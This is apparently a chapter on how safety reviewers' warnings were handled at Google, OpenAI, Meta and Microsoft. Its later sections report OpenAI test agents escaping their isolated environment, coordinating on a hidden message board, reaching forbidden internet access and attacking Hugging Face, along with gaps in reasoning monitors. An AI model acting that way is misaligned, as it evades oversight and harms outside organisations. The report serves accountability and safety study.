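Vulnerability reports rarely include what reviewers told the company before launch, but reporters sometimes find out from employees who talk to them or leak messages. That is how outsiders learned about the arguments inside Google over its chatbot Bard in early 2023, and about many of the objections at OpenAI to an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The objectors at both companies were mostly safety reviewers and advisers, not security staff.

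### Google's "code red"

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google had done much of the research behind it but had no comparable product, and by December its leaders had declared a "code red". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and what 18 current and former workers said.

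Google scored new products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. That December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, met the responsible innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles. She suggested they might have to compromise to release products faster. Child safety still required a score of 100%. But she said fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%, and that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

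The article doesn't explain how Google calculated the scores. If they were the share of test cases a product passed, lowering the required score from 99% to 80 or 85% would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures. Gennai spoke loosely and may have been thinking aloud. But she gave speed as the reason, and the article mentions no new evidence that biased answers did less harm than Google had thought.

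When Google asked employees to test Bard, one called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

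### Two accounts of the risk evaluation

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They thought it wasn't ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the launch, according to a New York Times report carried by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. The Times's sources said she took the recommendation out of the document and played down the severity of the risks.

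Gennai gave a different account, telling Bloomberg that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and that, because Bard was an experiment, reviewers weren't supposed to comment on whether it should go ahead.

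These accounts conflict over whether she made the risks look smaller or larger. They conflict less over the recommendation, because in her reply, as the Times reported it, she explained why a recommendation didn't belong in the document but didn't address whether she had removed it. The senior leaders may therefore have read a long list of risks without learning that two reviewers considered them reason enough to stop, though someone may have told them in person. Neither news organisation published the evaluation.

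Microsoft's 2012 security rules avoid this problem by having the reviewer help write the report that goes to the executives. A company could do the same for safety reviews with little extra effort. A manager who disagrees with a reviewer's recommendation can say so in a covering note, and the executives can read both.

### What the word "experiment" changed

Reviewers of a finished product normally judge whether it is ready. According to Gennai, reviewers of an experiment only listed the risks and left that judgement to others.

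The label also made a lower standard easier to defend in public. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought people might forgive a product's flaws if the company called it an experiment. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) quotes audio of a March 2 company meeting at which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "when we launch, we'll make clear it's an experimental product". Google later told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. This may be true, since those debates went back years, but Pichai's remark suggests that Google settled on the label before senior leaders considered the two reviewers' evaluation.

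Google did limit the launch. On March 21, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), an announcement by two Google vice-presidents, invited people in the United States and Britain to sign up for access. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation and warned users in a pop-up that Bard would sometimes be wrong. The announcement included an answer in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong.

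This resembles a staged release, except that Google named no result that would make it stop. Hsiao and Collins promised to add more countries and languages over time. Pichai had told staff that products like Bard get better as more people use them, and by that reasoning even a bad result is a reason to continue. A disclaimer works better for errors that users can easily check, such as a wrong answer about a houseplant, than for bad diving advice, which may injure a diver before he finds out it was wrong.

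### Reviews that most product teams could skip

Bard did get an ethics review, though two employees told Bloomberg that such reviews were almost entirely voluntary for Google's products and features. The exceptions were research papers and Google Cloud's customer deals and releases. AI research in delicate areas such as biometrics or children also needed a "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team. Workers also said that safety and ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them.

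More senior staff heard something similar. After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai recalled him telling them that this was the company's priority and adding, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. A voluntary review depends on product teams' goodwill, so such pressure can weaken it even if no written rule changes.

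One former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness as a distraction from "real work", to the point that it affected a performance review. The responsible-AI team lost at least three people in layoffs that January, including its head of governance and programs. Google's ethics staff, like those in the interview studies, could advise but not make decisions, and by spring some of them thought speaking up was futile. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that worked on it.

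Microsoft had more formal policies, but five current and former employees told the Times that it didn't consistently enforce or follow them. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. That month Microsoft laid off the remaining members of an ethics team that had documented concerns about its new Bing chatbot. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

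### The chatbots Google held back

Some Google employees thought the company had been too cautious before 2023, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. Two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA. They asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant and to offer a public demonstration, but executives repeatedly refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it didn't meet Google's principles on safety and fairness.

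Google's review standards helped to stop this launch, though executives had other motives too. Current and former employees told the Journal that the executives worried about Google's reputation and about the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. A spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons. ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* quotes John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who thought Google had hesitated because it didn't consider the technology "really ready for a product yet".

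Google's caution had drawbacks. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released chatbots that played figures such as Socrates or a psychologist. The public got a chatbot from the same researchers anyway, from a start-up with less of a reputation to protect. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's own engineers had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models, so they often started by trying out ideas on other companies' models.

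Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, so in March 2023 Google was releasing a descendant of the chatbot it had held back since 2020. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate in the meantime. Some staff told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Others wanted to release new technology quickly so that public feedback could improve it. In *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, Victor describes how a new pace called "Bard speed", at which a legal review could start and finish in a day, startled some employees and invigorated others.

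The claim that Bard was safer than its rivals is a marginal-risk argument. If people were going to ask ChatGPT for diving advice anyway, a somewhat safer chatbot might reduce the number of accidents. The argument is weaker if Google's name led people to believe answers they would have doubted elsewhere. The argument also lets every company use its competitors' launches as the baseline for its own. Neither Bloomberg nor the Times reported an injury caused by Bard, but both published within about a month of the launch, too early to judge whether the two reviewers were right.

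Google cited the same AI principles when it withheld Meena in 2020 and when it released Bard in 2023. The product had changed in between, but the employees' accounts suggest that the change in Google's business mattered more. In 2020 a bad chatbot could embarrass the company, but by 2023 the company could lose users if it didn't have a chatbot.

### The objections to ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, citing a principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age limits on films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Two months earlier he had said he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added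 a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, which could boost short-term growth.

Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being, made up of outside experts in fields such as psychology and psychiatry, discussed the adult mode plan with company officials in January 2026. They warned that users could become emotionally attached to the chatbot and that minors could gain access, according to NDTV's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* describes the council as unanimously opposed and quotes one member's warning that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council had no veto, and OpenAI wrote on its page about the council, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

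OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers used sexual material to reverse this training, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The article also reports that some employees couldn't see how adult mode served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and that some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

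A reviewer could accept Altman's principle and still oppose the launch, because Altman had attached conditions to it. OpenAI had to keep minors out and respond appropriately to adults in a mental health crisis. To keep minors out, it relied on software that estimates a user's age from behaviour. In tests the software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at 100 million a week. At that error rate, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults, though many of them would never ask for erotica. OpenAI could lower the number by treating every doubtful user as a minor, but that would shut out more of the adults whose freedom Altman was defending. It could also check identity documents, but users would lose some privacy.

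The worry about emotional attachment applies to adults too, but the case for letting people decide for themselves is stronger here. The feelings at risk are their own, and it isn't obvious why a software company should make that choice for them. Still, they can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured. When OpenAI eventually halted the project, it cited the need for long-term research into how intimate chats affect users, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

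### The dismissal of a policy executive

Ryan Beiermeister was vice-president of product policy at OpenAI, where her team wrote the rules and safeguards for using its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought the company's protections against child-exploitation content were too weak and that it couldn't adequately keep adult material from teenagers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

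OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, over an accusation that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also said she had made valuable contributions.

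No published evidence settles whether the accusation is true or whether her objections contributed to the dismissal. Headlines that mention her objections and the dismissal in one sentence imply a connection that the reporting doesn't establish.

### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 and then delayed it again. At that point it still planned to explore a later release, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. In late March it put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that the feature still had no launch date.

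It isn't clear which objection stopped adult mode. The advisers had opposed the plan in January and OpenAI kept working on it, so their opposition wasn't enough by itself. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objections may have been decisive. OpenAI was also cutting projects its executives considered peripheral, and in the same week announced that it was closing its video app, Sora. It might have gone ahead with a feature it expected to be very profitable, despite the same warnings.

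Altman's early announcement probably helped the objectors because it gave advisers, investors and the public five months to respond to a product that didn't exist yet. Microsoft's early announcement of Recall similarly gave outsiders time to examine that feature.

### How far to trust the leaks

Most of the people who described the Bard decision were anonymous. The critics Bloomberg named were former employees, and some had left before the reviewers wrote their evaluation. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in February 2021 after the company accused her of violating its code of conduct. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, resigned in early 2023, complaining of censorship. Both can describe how Google treated ethics staff, but both had reasons to be angry with the company, and neither worked there when senior leaders approved Bard.

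The Times and Bloomberg give similar accounts of the evaluation, but these may not be independent, since the same few people could have spoken to both. Similarly, many outlets covered adult mode, but most of the inside information comes from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Some details also change as other outlets repeat them. The Next Web gives the age check's error rate as about 10% of users, while NDTV and The Decoder give 12% of minors.

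People who leak documents choose which ones to leak, so the leaked comments about Bard don't show how many testers were satisfied, or how many of the 7,000 people who saw the plea not to launch agreed with it. Harsh comments were also partly a sign that the testing worked, because Google had asked its whole staff to look for wrong answers. Fortune (2023) describes later messages in which people working on Bard doubted its usefulness, and Google called that debate "routine and unsurprising". The reviewers' recommendation is stronger evidence than any of these comments, because judging the risks was their job.

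Leaks don't always favour reviewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on memos in which Meta employees urged the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Companies' replies need as much caution as their critics' claims, and the most reliable facts are those both sides accept. For Bard, both sides agree that Gennai changed the reviewers' evaluation before it went to senior leaders, and that Google launched the chatbot as an experiment soon afterwards.

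Reporters are least likely to hear about disputes that people settle quietly. A reviewer who gets a feature changed has little reason to talk to the press, and the product team has no reason to. Bard's sign-up list or its cap on exchanges, for example, may have begun as a reviewer's demand that was met but never leaked. Companies' own announcements have the opposite bias, because a company gains more from publicising a launch it stopped, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, than from publicising one it should have stopped.

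## Court records and investigations: Meta's companion chatbots and OpenAI's model tests

Lawsuits can make internal documents public even if nobody leaks them. During discovery, a stage of American court cases, each side must hand over relevant records that the other requests, and some become public when lawyers attach them to a filing. A state attorney general can also subpoena records before suing. Internal messages usually carry a date and a sender, so they can show who knew about a risk and when. The senders didn't yet know how the launch would turn out, unlike someone who writes a postmortem or talks to a reporter years later.

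These records are still a biased sample. Lawyers publish the messages that help their case, and states rarely sue over a launch that hurt nobody. Court filings therefore contain many warnings that companies ignored before something went wrong, and few that they followed or that proved mistaken.

The Meta records concern child-protection staff, who are safety reviewers. The warnings at OpenAI were about tests of new models. Security and safety work overlapped in those tests because the attackers turned out to be the company's own AI agents.

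### The objections to Meta's companion chatbots

Meta released companion chatbots in early 2024. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already suing the company over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and he obtained internal messages about the chatbots through discovery. The messages became public on January 26, 2026, and DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, quotes many of them.

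In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block adults from creating these characters because "it sexualizes minors".

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations could become the main thing teenagers did with the chatbots. He asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"?

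Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apparently agreed with part of this. In a February message, an employee relayed his view that companions shouldn't have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, and that adults shouldn't use under-18 characters for romance. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have "racier conversation" about sex. He thought Meta should present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

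In March, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

### Who refused parental controls

The safety staff seem to have won the argument over adults' use of under-18 characters, at least in principle. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal still found overtly sexualized underage characters among Meta's chatbots, so either Meta hadn't carried out the decision or its safeguards had failed.

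They lost the argument over parental controls. The evidence that Zuckerberg made that decision is indirect, since it comes from one employee telling another what the AI group's leaders had said. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited, and the exchange between Sinha and Davis doesn't show whether anyone passed their objections on to him. A product leader can end a dispute by invoking the chief executive, and a reviewer can't easily check whether the chief executive made the decision.

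Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults creating under-18 characters for romance. The messages DZRH News quotes support him on both points, but in the replies it quotes, Stone didn't address who had refused parental controls.

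A written risk acceptance would have answered that question, and staff who doubted the phrase "Mark decision" could have checked it.

The principle of choice is also a poor reason to refuse parental controls. It supports letting adults talk about sex with a chatbot, much as Sam Altman argued for ChatGPT's adult mode. But a switch that turns the chatbot off for children gives their parents a choice. Meta could have answered that overcautious parents would deprive some teenagers of a useful product, but that argument is about who should choose, not about censorship.

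Meta later changed its position on parental controls. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's guidelines had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and Meta said the passage was an error. In October Meta announced that it was building tools to give parents more control. The announcement came about 19 months after its staff complained that leaders had refused parental controls, and only after the press and members of Congress had criticised the product. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until an updated version was ready, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The suspension came shortly before the release of the messages and the scheduled trial, but Meta presented it as part of its earlier promise of parental controls.

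### What the $942 million judgment covered

New Mexico won its case against Meta in two stages, according to the state Department of Justice's own account, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. A judge then ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a harm to the public that a court can order someone to stop. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for young people's mental health and to make supervised changes over five years.

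The state sued Meta in December 2023, before the company released the chatbots. The state's summary lists claims about deceptive statements on safety, recommendation algorithms, missing age checks and addictive design. The changes it lists include limits on minors' time on the platforms, a ban on overnight notifications to minors, and blocks on nude images. Neither list mentions chatbots, so the $942 million total should not be treated as a penalty for them. The messages about the chatbots may have affected how the judge or jurors saw Meta, but the summary gives no evidence that they did.

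The case still matters to reviewers because the state alleged that Meta had deceived the public by calling its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. A reviewer's written objection can therefore become evidence against a company that publicly claims the opposite. That gives executives a reason to deal with the objection before launch, though some may instead discourage employees from putting objections in writing.

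### Two warnings about OpenAI's tests

The best evidence that OpenAI was warned comes from a leak. Two employees emailed top executives months before the company lost control of some of its agents, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

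The Times saw the messages, so the evidence for the exchange is stronger than a former employee's memory of a meeting. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees, but OpenAI's account of the tests partly supports it.

Other employees had complained about security for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had warned top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI spokeswoman Elana Widmann replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

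Those complaints were mostly about how easily outsiders might steal OpenAI's technology. They make it more plausible that leaders gave security a low priority, but they don't show that anyone else foresaw the trouble with the tests.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on August 26. The table lists the main points when OpenAI's staff, by the company's account, noticed something and could have acted.

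| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages on an improvised board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
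| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added protections |
| July 7 | No new finding reported | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

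The advice on June 27 may have seemed reasonable at the time, though it sounds careless now. A test of hacking skill will set off security alarms even when it works as intended, and responders may have seen many harmless alerts of this kind. Outsiders can't judge the advice fairly without knowing how many they had seen. But the responders had also recognised that agents were communicating through a service meant for installing software, which wasn't part of the test.

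The larger failure came afterwards, when the leaders in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board, although on-call staff had known about it in June. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired it, without understanding that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who approved the July 7 restart. A reviewer who objected that day would have needed to know what the on-call staff had learned ten days earlier and whom to tell.

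The account supports the two employees' complaint about monitoring. OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour, but it didn't run that software on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made the software better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Better monitoring might not have been enough either, since the alert on June 27 reached people who let the test continue.

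Nothing published connects the employees' emails directly to the decision on June 27. The executives knew that employees were worried about monitoring, and the on-call staff knew that agents were misbehaving, but it isn't clear whether anyone knew both.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers based their findings on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and relied heavily on AI tools to read them.

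OpenAI limited the researchers' review to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers also didn't investigate the managers, so they could establish what the agents did but not why staff let the tests continue. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

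The researchers also admit that a harsh report might make other companies reluctant to invite investigators, and that this consideration affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. A state investigator has less reason to worry about being invited back, but needs a subpoena to get the records that OpenAI gave these researchers voluntarily.

The reporter Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether clearer limits on what the agents were allowed to do might have helped.

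### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. Bonta makes the factual claims "based on information and belief", which means he believes them but may not know them first-hand. OpenAI can contest all of them in court.

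Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His office says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). The 80 figure is fairly credible because Bonta attributes it to OpenAI, which could easily contradict him if it were wrong, but it is harder to interpret. METR reports that the July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents, so 80 incidents could be a small share of all tests. But a single incident can involve hundreds of agents, and the count doesn't measure how serious each one was.

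*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the state's allegations that agents took data from Australian government websites and reached the system that holds OpenAI's own passwords and keys. The company has also told dozens of outside organisations that agents got into their networks.

Bonta's claims about what OpenAI's leaders knew will need more evidence. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The emails the Times saw would help him, but his office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case reaches discovery, he can demand the executives' replies.

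The complaint and OpenAI's published account differ on how OpenAI learned it had lost control. Bonta says OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without identifying OpenAI's agents as the cause. Either way, OpenAI found out roughly a week after its agents first broke in.

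OpenAI has conceded part of the state's argument about missed signs. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That argument doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests, though it may be a good reason to regulate the whole industry.

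Bonta wants the court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. He relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, so companies that aren't frontier developers can be sued on the same grounds. The company behind the mail assistant could face a similar claim if it told customers it closely monitored the assistant while its own reviewers were complaining that it didn't.

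### Why an argument about testing is also about shipping

OpenAI runs tests like these to measure what a model can do and decide which safeguards it needs before release. Longer tests may delay the release, so an employee who asks for better monitoring is also asking for time the product team had expected to use for the launch, even if the employee has no objection to the model itself. In their reply to the two employees, the executives cited the release dates to justify the pace of testing.

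According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week in 2024 to meet a launch date. It told its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to deploy a model, that the group would have only limited time to analyse the results. The group could still object, but it had less time to find reasons to do so.

OpenAI's executives could reasonably argue for testing quickly. A company that delays its tests knows less about its models in the meantime, and it has to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test, so it would have learned much less about the model's abilities with those protections on. But the two employees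 were worried about monitoring, and a company can monitor a test closely with the safeguards off.

The attack is also less closely tied to a shipping decision than the emails suggest. An internal research model drove most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, played a smaller part. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a launch review wouldn't necessarily have covered it.

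An agent that can send messages or reach the internet may harm outsiders while the company is still deciding whether it is safe. Launch reviews usually miss this risk because they are designed on the assumption that a product can't hurt people before its release. The mail assistant would pose the same problem on a smaller scale if its reviewer ran the 200 tests with real mail and working outside addresses, because the 4 failures would be actual leaks. Someone therefore has to approve the test conditions before anyone can use the results to judge the launch.

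### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays" to its research. Executives had refused to let monitoring slow the tests, and the company then lost more time than better monitoring might have taken.

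AsiaOne reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August. The company also isolated its test environments more strictly and began requiring the software that reads models' reasoning to run during all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

When OpenAI's monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, it pages researchers and security engineers at any hour. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule reverses the burden of proof in the Columbia case, where engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before managers would act.

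The 30-minute rule alone might not have changed the outcome on June 27. After confirming that the alert was real, responders advised that the test could continue. OpenAI therefore also needs a rule for confirmed problems. It is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents, which the responders had found. It also promised to specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

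These changes should help a reviewer who objects during a test, because pausing becomes the expected response rather than a judgement call. The evidence that they work comes mostly from OpenAI, since METR's inquiry excluded the planned fixes. A false alert that delays an important release will show whether the new rules work. If executives then criticise the person who paused the test, responders will learn to hesitate again.

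### Whether anyone bypassed the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which began as a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, has also come up in accusations of skipped reviews. The oldest concerns a 2022 test in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times in an article carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft was testing a version of Bing with GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test.

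Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied in the article that the tests had used GPT-4 or any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

Later reporting contradicts the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The magazine reported that Microsoft did test GPT-4 through Bing in India, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the deployment was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

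The test probably went ahead without approval, given the range of sources behind the later account. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had used the board's process to review GPT-4, but that review could have happened after the Indian test and before the wider release. If the New Yorker is right, Microsoft acted as though it could run the test before the review. The people in India who used that version of Bing did not know they were part of the test.

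The other accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, and came up in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra. An expert witness, assuming Molo would prove these claims, said a nonprofit's board couldn't accept such conduct.

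According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley also testified that Altman had wrongly said the legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review by an internal safety board. Even if he said that, someone else may have sent the model to the board anyway, so her testimony doesn't establish that it skipped the review. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But Musk had sued over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the model was reviewed.

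The clearest case of a missed safety review at Microsoft seems to have been an accident. In April 2024 a Microsoft research group in Beijing published an AI model and withdrew it within hours. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, and an employee said the company's rules required the DSB's approval before anyone could publish a model. Nothing stopped the researchers from publishing without approval, so compliance evidently depended on the team remembering the rule. Microsoft could not delete the copies that people had downloaded before it withdrew the model.
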